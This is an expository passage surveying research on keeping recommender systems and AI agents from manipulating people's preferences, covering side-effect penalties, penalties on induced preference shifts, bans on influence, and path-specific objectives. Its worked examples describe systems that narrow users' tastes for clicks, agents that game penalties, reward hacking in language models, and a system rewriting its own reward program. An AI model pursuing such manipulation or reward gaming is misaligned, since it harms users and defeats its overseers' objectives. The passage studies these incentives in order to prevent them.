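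### Charging for departures from a baseline

Nobody can list everything that an agent must not damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead charge the agent whenever the world differs from a baseline state. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation from it, and $\beta$ sets the price. They prefer a penalty to a constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a constraint against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however high its reward. A penalty lets the reward for the omelette outweigh the charge for the eggs, while the second or two saved by walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the charge for the vase. Against manipulation,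 this flexibility is a weakness, because enough extra clicks will outweigh the charge for changing a user.

Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalize this from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and charges it for changing how well it could pursue them:

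$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could still earn on auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary rewards prevented side effects. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, since an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied a penalty derived from this one to a language-model agent in a text adventure game. Ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and average reward fell from 54 to 49.

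A badly chosen baseline can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent crosses a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so if the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would smash it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase is broken in it, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. On a scale from 0 (undesired behavior) to 1 (desired behavior), most versions of the penalty scored 0 with these baselines, while agents without any penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98. Turner and colleagues introduced a "stepwise inaction" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing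 at that moment. It produced neither fault.

### Predicting how a recommender will change its users

A person's tastes also change on their own, and nobody can observe them directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) address both problems by learning a model of users from records of past clicks.

At each step, the recommender shows a selection of items (a "slate"), and the user picks one. A vector $u_t$ represents the user's preferences, another vector $x_t$ represents the chosen item, and the engagement is their dot product $u_t^\top x_t$. In the experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle. An item that points the same way as the user's preferences gives an engagement of 1, one at a right angle gives 0, and one that points the opposite way gives −1.

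Carroll and colleagues assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, in which the probability of picking an item grows exponentially with its engagement. They then train a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, on past slates and clicks. The network estimates the user's next preferences, the assumed rule converts that estimate into a prediction of the next click, and training improves the match between predicted and actual clicks. The records don't include preferences, so the network has to learn from clicks alone how tastes change.

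A company can use this model to test a new recommender before deploying it to real users. The recommender proposes a slate, the model simulates a click, the slate and click are added to the user's history, and the process repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences.

The penalty also requires estimating how the user's preferences would have developed if a different recommender had been used from the start. One network infers the user's initial preferences from later clicks, and another predicts how they would have changed under the other recommender. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the plain forecasts.

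Inferring preferences from clicks requires an assumed choice rule, because different preferences can produce the same clicks. Carroll and colleagues' forecasts were still good when the rule was slightly wrong, but got worse as its error grew.

### Safe shifts and the price of leaving them

Carroll and colleagues penalize a recommender for departing from "safe shifts", changes in preferences that a designer has some reason to trust, rather than trying to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change, which makes the user's initial preferences the baseline. The other is the way preferences would change under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, the baseline would be what a user would come to want with access to all content, the ability to process it and full control over the result. Random recommendations are a practical substitute because they at least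 aren't chosen to serve the recommender's objective.

The distance between the preferences that a recommender $\pi$ produces and a safe course is

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[ (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}} \right].$$

The distance is the score of the items the user chose under $\pi$ by the user's current preferences, minus their score by the preferences the user would have had on the safe course. In the news example, extreme content gets 9 clicks a day from a narrow user but is worth only 2 by that user's original tastes, so each day the user is narrow adds 7 to the distance.

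The full objective is engagement minus $\nu_1$ times the distance from initial preferences and $\nu_2$ times the distance from natural shifts. Since each distance contains present engagement, we can collect terms and divide by $1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2$, which leaves a weighted sum:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[ (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} + w_1 (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_0 + w_2 (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{random}} \right], \qquad w_i = \frac{\nu_i}{1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2}.$$

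The recommender's reward now depends on the preferences of three versions of the user: the present one, the original one and the one that random recommendations would have produced. This weighting works only if the two rates add up to less than 1. If they add up to more, present engagement gets a negative weight, and the recommender is rewarded for showing people things they currently dislike.

Suppose the news user's tastes would stay varied under random recommendations. Both baselines are then the user's original tastes, so the two weights add together. Under those tastes, ordinary content is worth 5 clicks a day and extreme content is worth 2.

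| Plan | Actual clicks | Clicks by original tastes | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never push | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| push on day 1 | 83 | 20 | 103 | 123 |

Pushing adds 33 actual clicks and loses 30 as measured by the user's original tastes, so it stops being optimal only when the total weight on original tastes exceeds 33/30, or 1.1. Below that point, the penalty doesn't change the recommender's behavior. If narrow users clicked 15 times a day instead of 9, the threshold would rise to 2.9, and a weight of 2 would no longer prevent pushing. A designer who doesn't know how many clicks manipulation would add can't tell whether the penalty is large enough.

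The distance also has a gap, because it measures the feed, not the user. A recommender can narrow a user's tastes and then show a feed that the original user would have liked fairly well. Suppose the recipes and celebrity news that disguised narrow days under a budget, and lost one click a day, also raise the feed's value by the original tastes to 4. Pushing on day 1 and padding afterward then gives 74 actual clicks and 38 by the original tastes. That beats never pushing at any weight below 2, including weights at which pushing without padding no longer does.

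### What happened to the simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because checking it requires knowing users' true preferences. The users' initial preferences lay around 130° on the circle, with a standard deviation of 20°. Users whose preferences were near 80° picked the items they liked more reliably and so generated more engagement, and this effect was stronger near 270°.

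Preferences changed according to a rule from an economic model in which people drift toward tastes that will be convenient to have. The simulated users expected future slates to consist mostly of whatever was most common in the current one, and their tastes shifted toward it. A recommender could therefore steer users' preferences by filling their slates with one kind of content. Users' preferences drifted toward 80° under random recommendations, but a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-run engagement drove them to 270°.

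Carroll and colleagues trained the user model on 7,500 of the 10,000 click trajectories, each of length 10. They compared the long-run recommender with a myopic one, which maximizes only the reward of the current step, and trained each with and without the penalty. The penalized versions gave equal weight to all three terms. In the first set of runs, they trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them using the true rules of preference change.

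| Score over an episode | Myopic | Long-run | Myopic, penalized | Long-run, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by present preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random slates | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28 and the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, though it is about 30%. The drop is only about 8% relative to the unpenalized myopic recommender, so a company that has not yet adopted long-run optimization would lose much less engagement.

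The myopic recommender also pulled users toward 270°, though less strongly, so a system can shift preferences without planning to. Adding the penalty raised its engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. A myopic system ignores how today's slate affects tomorrow's engagement, so changing its objective can raise or lower later engagement by accident. Carroll and colleagues call its behavior under the penalty "somewhat arbitrary".

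The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the summed metric, so its rise shows that training worked but is only weak evidence that the penalty helped users. Whether a high sum is good for users depends on whether the two safe shifts were good choices, which the experiment assumed. The plots of users' preferences provide somewhat more independent evidence, since preferences stayed closer to their initial and natural courses under the penalized long-run recommender. The distance can also mislead as a measure of change. For that recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93. This is negative because its items suited users' original tastes better than their present ones, so the "penalty" for departing from the original tastes was a small bonus.

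A real company would have to train the recommender on the learned model of users. Carroll and colleagues did this in the second set of runs and scored the results by both the true rules and the model's estimates.

| Long-run recommender trained in the learned simulator | Engagement | True sum | Sum estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| unpenalized | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| penalized | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

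The penalty worked about as well as before, and the estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly. But while the model's estimate for the harmless recommender was accurate, its estimate for the manipulative one was more than twice the true score. One likely reason is that none of the training data came from a recommender that pursued engagement. In half of the trajectories, the recommender showed a uniform mix of all content 80% of the time, and in the other half it chose among slates at random. A user model will tend to be least reliable about recommenders that treat people in ways its data don't contain, and those are the recommenders a company most needs to detect.

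Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real settings may differ. Real tastes also depend on beliefs about the world, and a model may need far more, and more varied, data to capture that. The designer has to supply the choice rule. Carroll and colleagues use "preferences" to mean whatever drives a person's behavior at the moment, which may be a poor guide to what the person wants in the long run. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, whereas real users can close the app.

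### Which baseline to charge against

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a baseline in the side-effects literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging performance. The baseline doesn't have to be good, so a departure from it can be an improvement. With every baseline proposed so far, the penalty misses some harms and applies to some changes that people would welcome.

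If the baseline is a person's initial preferences, a recommender can gain by keeping people as they are, as in the case of Bob the conspiracy theorist. It is penalized even for changes it did not cause, such as when someone leaves home and takes up cooking, much as the agent in the restaurant is penalized if the customer eats the sushi. Carroll and colleagues themselves call this baseline "very crude". Kanwal and Tran add that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, so one that suits a settled adult may be wrong for a teenager.

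A penalty based on initial preferences also ignores any harm done before they were measured. In the X experiment, 76% of participants were already using the algorithmic feed when Gauthier and colleagues recruited them. Switching these users to a chronological feed had no significant effect on their attitudes, partly because they kept following the activist accounts they had found through the algorithm. If X had introduced a penalty at that point, it would have treated most users' attitudes as unaffected by the algorithm and penalized the recommender for moving them back.

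Using inaction as the baseline avoids penalizing a recommender for changes that would have happened anyway, but it's unclear what inaction means for a recommender. It could be an empty page, a chronological feed or no app at all, and each would lead people to different tastes. This baseline also removes the penalty for any harm that would have occurred without the system. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in it. Similarly, a recommender wouldn't be penalized for radicalizing a user whom a rival app would have radicalized. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that inaction is not a safe baseline for systems that need to act continuously.

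This baseline can also reward a system for undoing a benefit it produced, as with the rescued vase. Suppose an app earns a reward when a user starts to enjoy exercise. If the user would never have enjoyed it without the app, the penalty applies every later day that the enjoyment lasts, so the app gains by letting the enjoyment fade.

Stepwise inaction removes that incentive by penalizing each change only once, but it then uses the changed user as the new reference. In the news example, a single penalty on the day of the push would have to exceed 33 clicks to prevent it, while a penalty applied on every narrow day would have to exceed only about 3.7. Krakovna and colleagues reduce this problem by predicting what would happen with and without the action and including the later differences in the penalty.

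Even then, the stepwise baseline discourages repairs. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The projection penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, so it has no reason to close the door behind it. Likewise, a recommender that had drawn someone into conspiracy theories would be penalized once for that change. Leading the person back out would not remove that penalty, and would add another because it would count as a new change.

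Random recommendations are easier to define than inaction, and a company can run them. But a random feed reflects whatever content the platform holds. If extreme publishers produce most of it, random recommendations will also lead users toward extreme tastes, and that shift will count as natural. Suppose that random slates would make the news user narrow from day 2, and that ordinary content earns 3 clicks a day from a narrow user. With equal weights, pushing on day 1 then scores 83 + 20 + 83 = 186, and never pushing scores 50 + 50 + 32 = 132. Pushing was ahead by 33 clicks without a penalty, and the penalty increases its lead to 54.

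A random feed is also a poor standard for judging good changes. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but object that some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. A user who is glad to have discovered jazz through recommendations has moved as far from where a random feed would have led as one who has developed a gambling habit. Ashton and Franklin argue that only people's preferences about their own preferences can distinguish these cases. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so a recommender that changed his taste would benefit him.

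Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could forecast how an item will change a user and ask for consent first, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers. This would catch unwelcome changes that no baseline detects, but it needs forecasts as good as those the penalty requires. They also concede that a system could first shift the user's higher-level preferences and then obtain consent honestly.

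Another way to allow welcome changes is to penalize only bad ones. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does this for side effects, keeping the stepwise baseline but penalizing only negative effects on the environment. People can easily agree that breaking a vase is bad, but applying this method to political opinions would require somebody to rank them, which penalties on preference shift were supposed to avoid.

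Users can also enforce a baseline themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who notice that a feed is moving their opinions and respond by clicking less. A user who gradually stops using the platform returns to their original opinion, while one who adjusts their clicking can keep the drift below a chosen limit and still get some value from the feed. This lets users choose their own limit, but it works only for drift they notice.

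### Evidence from real feeds and language models

Carroll and colleagues' penalty does not seem to have been tested on real users or language models so far. The closest evidence from real users comes from experiments that changed what people saw. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes and move them within the feed. Over 10 days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, this altered how 1,256 participants felt about their political opponents. A larger project randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative ranking algorithms, which ran across three platforms for six months. Its main result is the title of its summary, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to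 Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

These experiments suggest that a recommender system can protect users without losing anything close to 30% of engagement. However, their designers decided in advance which content or outcomes were bad, and the penalty is meant to work without that judgment. The penalty also requires a baseline for each individual user, while a control group supplies one only for the average user.

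A penalty for a chatbot would affect only the changes in users that its user model covers. If the model tracks political opinions but not, say, how much a person trusts their doctor or relies on the chatbot for advice, the chatbot can change those without penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a similar limitation with penalties on writing style. A language model that was learning to write counseling replies included more and more criteria in them, and the average number per reply almost tripled when nothing penalized this. With a growing list of penalties, the number rose in the same way until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered it.

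## Requiring preferences to develop as they would have without the system

A large enough gain outweighs a penalty on influence, and if influence is limited instead, an optimal policy uses all that the limit allows. The strictest alternative is to forbid influence altogether. Carroll and colleagues formalize this rule in their 2024 paper on changing and influenceable reward functions, as one of the eight objectives they compare. They conclude that it would often leave a system with nothing useful to do.

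### A reward function that can change

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function, so it can't represent a person who judges the same event differently before and after a system has changed them. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has the usual states and actions, plus a set $\Theta$ of "cognitive states" that the person might be in and a separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each of them. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's behavior, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function

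$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state. An article can thus change both what a reader knows about an election and the standard by which the reader judges the next article.

Each $R_\theta$ scores every possible step, including steps where the person is in a different cognitive state, just as a sober person can have firm views about how friends should treat them when they are drunk. Without such scores, the model could not represent someone who objects now to a future in which they are manipulated and happy about it. If we added the person's tastes to the state of an ordinary Markov decision process instead, each step would have only one score, most naturally the one the person would give at that moment.

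There may be no policy that is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call such a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous". The designer then has to choose which reward function counts at each step. They prove that any such choice turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, provided the state includes the history so far. Once the designer has chosen, standard training methods apply.

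### Influence relative to inaction

The definition of influence assumes an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing at every step. Over an episode, the person passes through a trajectory of cognitive states $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution of this trajectory under inaction. A policy $\pi$ influences the person's reward function if

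$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it does this.

Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive for influence counts some side effects that the instrumental control incentive leaves out. Suppose a system is rewarded only for acting unpredictably. Its optimal policy is to act at random, which may well change the preferences of people exposed to its actions. Those changes earn the system nothing, so it has no instrumental control incentive over anyone's preferences. It still has an incentive for influence, because the optimal policy disturbs the natural evolution of those preferences. Carroll and colleagues chose a broad definition because they doubt that accidental influence is generally harmless.

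A recommender can also have an instrumental control incentive without an incentive for influence, as when it gains by leaving its users' tastes varied. If those tastes would also have stayed varied under inaction, the optimal policy doesn't change them, so it doesn't count as influence.

### The constraint

The strict rule maximizes reward as the person judges it at each moment, considering only policies that leave the natural evolution intact:

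$$\max_{\pi} \; J_{\text{now}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Here $J_{\text{now}}(\pi)$ is the expected total reward over the episode, with each step scored by the person's reward function at that moment, $R_{\theta_t}$. Without the constraint, the rule becomes the "real-time reward" objective, which click-based reinforcement learning roughly follows and which can make manipulation optimal. The constraint is meant to make this objective safe by preventing the system from changing the person who does the scoring.

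In the news example, suppose users would stay varied if the recommender did nothing. Serving them also leaves them varied, so the recommender may do so and earn 50 clicks. It may not push anyone on any day, so it gives up the other 33 clicks. Because the rule compares whole trajectories, it also detects the opposite shifts that cancel out in Kanwal and Tran's averages.

The constraint doesn't protect each individual, however, because it only matches probabilities. Suppose one user in ten would develop narrow tastes without the recommender. A recommender that can both prevent and cause this change could keep those users' tastes varied and narrow the tastes of a different tenth who click more. The distribution of trajectories would be the same as under inaction, but a fifth of the users would end up with different tastes than they would otherwise have had. The formula also leaves a small gap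 at the end of the episode, because the trajectory stops at $\theta_{H-1}$, the person's state when the last action begins, and so omits that action's effect on them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the conspiracy example, the system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Whatever his current state, he will be a conspiracy theorist at the next step if the system shows them, and in his original state if it does nothing.

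| Score for one step | Shown theories | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| by the original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Over ten steps, showing Bob theories every time earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 in real-time reward, and leaving him alone earns 100. If every step is scored by Bob's initial judgment, showing theories earns −1,000 and leaving him alone still earns 100, so leaving him alone is better. An objective based on natural shifts also favors leaving him alone, because it scores each step by the judgment he would have had at that step if the system had done nothing.

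The answers change if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the episode begins. Initial judgment now gives 1,000 for showing him theories throughout. If the system did nothing, he would recover after one step, so the natural-shifts objective uses the conspiracy theorist's judgment only for the first step. Its optimal policy shows him theories once and then stops, scoring 100 + 9 × 10 = 190. Even this policy influences him, since he remains a conspiracy theorist for one step longer than he would have otherwise. Only the constrained objective requires the system to do nothing from the start, although Bob scores that first step at −100.

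A defender of real-time reward could reply that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, his original score should be far below −100 and should fall further as the episode gets longer. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets the original Bob set his score strategically to win. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the contest would never end.

Real-time reward can also override a judgment that all of a person's possible selves share. In another example, the original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet ten steps of inaction earn 50, while influencing the person at every step except the last earns 185, because the changed person scores both actions higher. Adding these scores together assumes that a point means the same to both selves, which is hard to justify.

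### Derek the reluctant poet

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can still give a system a reason to change them, as shown by a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he is a poet, he will hate it.

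Carroll and colleagues score the unhappy poet's life at −10 per step. Suppose ambitious Derek values each step spent as a poet at 10 and any other step at 0. Suppose also that encouragement at the first step makes him a poet from the second. Over ten steps, encouraging him throughout scores 90 by his initial judgment and −90 by the judgment he holds at each step. An assistant that maximizes the initial score will therefore make him a poet and keep him one. It would do the same if the poet's life felt a thousand times worse, because the −10 doesn't appear in its objective.

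The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if the system had not acted. Both objectives ignore the change in his preferences, but they still reward the change in his life that causes it.

| Whose judgment counts | Original Bob | Bob already a conspiracy theorist | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| the person at each moment (real-time) | show theories | show theories | leave alone |
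| the person at the start (initial) | leave alone | show theories | encourage |
| the person as they would be under inaction (natural shifts) | leave alone | show theories once | encourage |
| the person at each moment, with no influence allowed (constrained) | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |

Derek's new preferences are a by-product of his new life. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues concede is somewhat implausible, the system earns reward by changing the preferences themselves. Charlie always drinks one unit of water less than he aims to. He aims for two, drinks one and scores the result at −1. A system that maximizes reward by his initial judgment does best if he drinks two, so it makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but scores it at −5 because he is worried and still missing his target. Preferences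 drive behavior, so a system can have an incentive to control them even when its reward function never changes.

### How the ban forbids help

The constraint gives an acceptable answer for Bob and arguably for Derek, but it does so by making the system do nothing. Carroll and colleagues report that inaction is the only optimal policy in most of their examples. One of these is a personal trainer app that could nudge a tired user off the couch. It has the same numbers as the conspiracy theory example, so the constraint forbids the nudge too.

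Some products are meant to influence their users. A mathematics tutor is supposed to change what a student understands and perhaps also whether the student likes mathematics. A therapy chatbot is supposed to change habits of thought that the patient may at first endorse. If either works, its users' cognitive states develop differently from how they would have without it. The constraint prohibits this, so a tutor that satisfied it could teach a student only what the student would have learned anyway.

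Kanwal and Tran suggest that the appropriate baseline in education may be a human tutor instead of no intervention. An exact constraint would then let the system teach, but only with the same effects as the tutor. The system would violate it if a student learned faster or came to enjoy the subject more than with the tutor.

How restrictive the constraint is depends partly on what counts as a cognitive state. If beliefs count, a system can't tell someone that their train is late. If passing appetites count, it can't serve them breakfast, because they will no longer want breakfast afterward. Carroll and colleagues think such changes generally shouldn't count as changes in the reward function, but they note that existing methods for learning what people want don't cleanly separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases. Leaving beliefs out creates another problem, because the constraint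 would then permit a system to deceive people as long as their preferences developed as they would have without the system.

The constraint is also hard to satisfy because it requires exact equality. Almost anything a person reads will slightly change the probability of some later preference, and any difference violates the constraint. An experiment with a finite number of users could show that any influence is probably below some limit, but not that there is none. A usable version would therefore need a tolerance, so it would limit influence rather than rule it out.

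The rule also has the same problem of defining inaction. In one example, a recommender can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more at first but leaves users disillusioned with the feed. To apply their definitions, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were treated as inaction instead, a system that kept its users' trust by showing them news would violate the constraint.

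The ban does prevent one harm that is easy to overlook, which is holding people in place. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model users whose personal assistants remember what they used to value. At each step, a user's values move a fraction $w$ of the way toward those that suit current circumstances and a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the assistant's model of the user. That model moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward the user's actual values, so it is always somewhat out of date. If circumstances drift at a steady speed $v$, and we ignore random variation and differences between users, these rules imply that users settle at a distance of

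$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

behind their circumstances. Without the assistant, the distance would be $v/w$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the assistant triples it.

This assistant isn't rewarded for changing anyone. It slows changes in people's values just by acting on the values they used to have, and the constraint would forbid this because their values would develop differently if the assistant did nothing. Updating the assistant's model faster reduces the extra lag but never eliminates it. The lag is harmful in Tomašev and colleagues' model partly because they assume that people do better when their values suit their circumstances.

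### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose an alternative that allows influence if none of a person's possible selves would object. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$J_\theta(\pi) \ge J_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Here $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when the same reward function, $R_\theta$, scores every step. Inaction always passes because it is compared with itself. To avoid choosing inaction needlessly, the full objective, ParetoUD, also requires that no other passing policy be better for one self and worse for none. Each self's scores are compared only with each other, so the method need not assume that a point of reward is worth the same to every self.

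The criterion can permit substantial influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with present-day Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. Persuading Taylor toward either career therefore passes, while inaction fails the second requirement. The criterion doesn't determine which career to choose, so the system would choose arbitrarily. Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting rules might help divide the gains fairly among Taylor's present and future selves.

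Such agreement is rare in the other examples. If the system shows Bob theories on $k$ of the ten steps, the original Bob's total is $100 - 110k$, which is worse than inaction for any $k$ above 0, so his veto leaves inaction as the only option. The unhappy poet likewise vetoes any encouragement for Derek, and the tired user vetoes the personal trainer's nudges.

Every self the system could bring about has a veto, including selves that would never exist if the system behaved well. Suppose Bob wants a fact-checking service, but some sequence of actions by the service could turn him into a conspiracy theorist who hates it. The service fails the criterion even if it would never take those actions. A system with more ways of changing people has to satisfy more hypothetical selves, so the criterion tends to become more restrictive as the system becomes more capable.

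Unanimity also doesn't guarantee that a person's life will go better as they experience it. In the water example, ParetoUD has the system make Charlie anxious enough to aim for three units, because each of his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one. But his score at each moment falls from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues say that the criterion harms no "self", which is true when each self judges both outcomes by a fixed standard. But the criterion doesn't count the harm of being turned from one self into another. They acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express preferences about changes in preference.

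### Deciding which changes are acceptable

Kanwal and Tran object that a standard which so often recommends inaction "collapses alignment into triviality". They overstate slightly when they say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, since Taylor's case is an exception. They also object more broadly that influence is neither bad nor avoidable. Schools deliberately shape children's values, and public health campaigns try to change people's desire to smoke. They conclude that designers need a standard for judging preference change, and they offer several limits in addition to their looser budget on influence.

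One of these limits, reflective endorsement, restricts how much a person may regret the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences. It would protect Derek, who ends up hating his life as a poet, but not Bob, who ends up a contented conspiracy theorist. Another limit, epistemic integrity, would probably protect Bob, because it forbids a system from increasing the expected error in factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. A good tutor would satisfy both limits, but so could the news recommender, if its extreme content contained no falsehoods and the users whose tastes it narrowed were happy with their new tastes. Epistemic integrity covers only factual error, not moral disagreement, so protecting people's political values would require another limit.

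*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on unstable human feedback, also tries to sort good changes from bad ones. It argues that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in a person's moral preferences, such as those that lead to well-formed views, and may ignore "illegitimate" ones, such as those that arise when someone hasn't considered all the information in front of them. Telling the two apart requires knowing what caused the change, which is often unclear from the person's choices alone. A complete ban on influence is appealing because it avoids this question.

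Another option is to compromise between a person's different selves. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argued in 2019 that people should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. No single self then has a veto, but the outcome depends heavily on the weights. If we weight the two Bobs' scores, the system leaves him alone only if the original Bob's judgment gets more than about 65% of the weight. Tomašev and colleagues also cite L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee, so anchoring people to their current values may cut them off from such experiences. This is a reason not to use initial preferences as the standard, but it doesn't settle how much weight a designer should give a self that the system itself would create.

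Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a definitive account of optimal behavior toward people whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage without one. Friends, teachers and doctors routinely help others whose preferences are changing, usually in ways that most of us find acceptable. Societies also make collective decisions despite proofs that no method of combining people's preferences has every desirable property. AI assistants might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without a definition of the best one.

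The comparison with human helpers is more encouraging about what a system could do than about how to train it. Unlike a teacher, reinforcement learning does something close to trying thousands of ways of changing a person and keeping whichever scores highest, so an objective that is only roughly right may still produce an unacceptable policy. Carroll and colleagues trained no systems under the constraint or the veto, and their examples assume that the designer already knows every reward function a person might have. Where no action would be welcome to all of a person's possible selves, they suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

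## Path-specific objectives

A path-specific objective allows a system to change people but gives it no credit for reward that comes from having changed them, so it has no reason to do so deliberately. A ban on influence, by contrast, would forbid changes in a person whether or not the system gains from them, which would stop a tutor from teaching. Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives in 2022 for delicate states such as political beliefs.

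### Subtle, manipulable and stable

A delicate state is both "subtle" (hard to write a reward for) and "manipulable" (easy to harm by deliberate action). Political beliefs are subtle because they may have no defensible ranking, but Farquhar and colleagues list other reasons a state can be subtle. Designers may agree that some outcomes are better but not trust themselves to write the ranking down. A reward may also be correct but impossible to enforce. For example, if the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, a system that rewrites the program can also delete the penalty for rewriting it. The law may forbid a reward, such as one for moving an asset's market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law regardless of the political consequences.

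Removing the incentive to influence a state deliberately makes a system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Path-specific objectives are meant for states that are stable but can still be manipulated. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots, but not if they fumble with it at random or use it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security, where having to type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't hinder an attacker, whereas a secret password guards against both.

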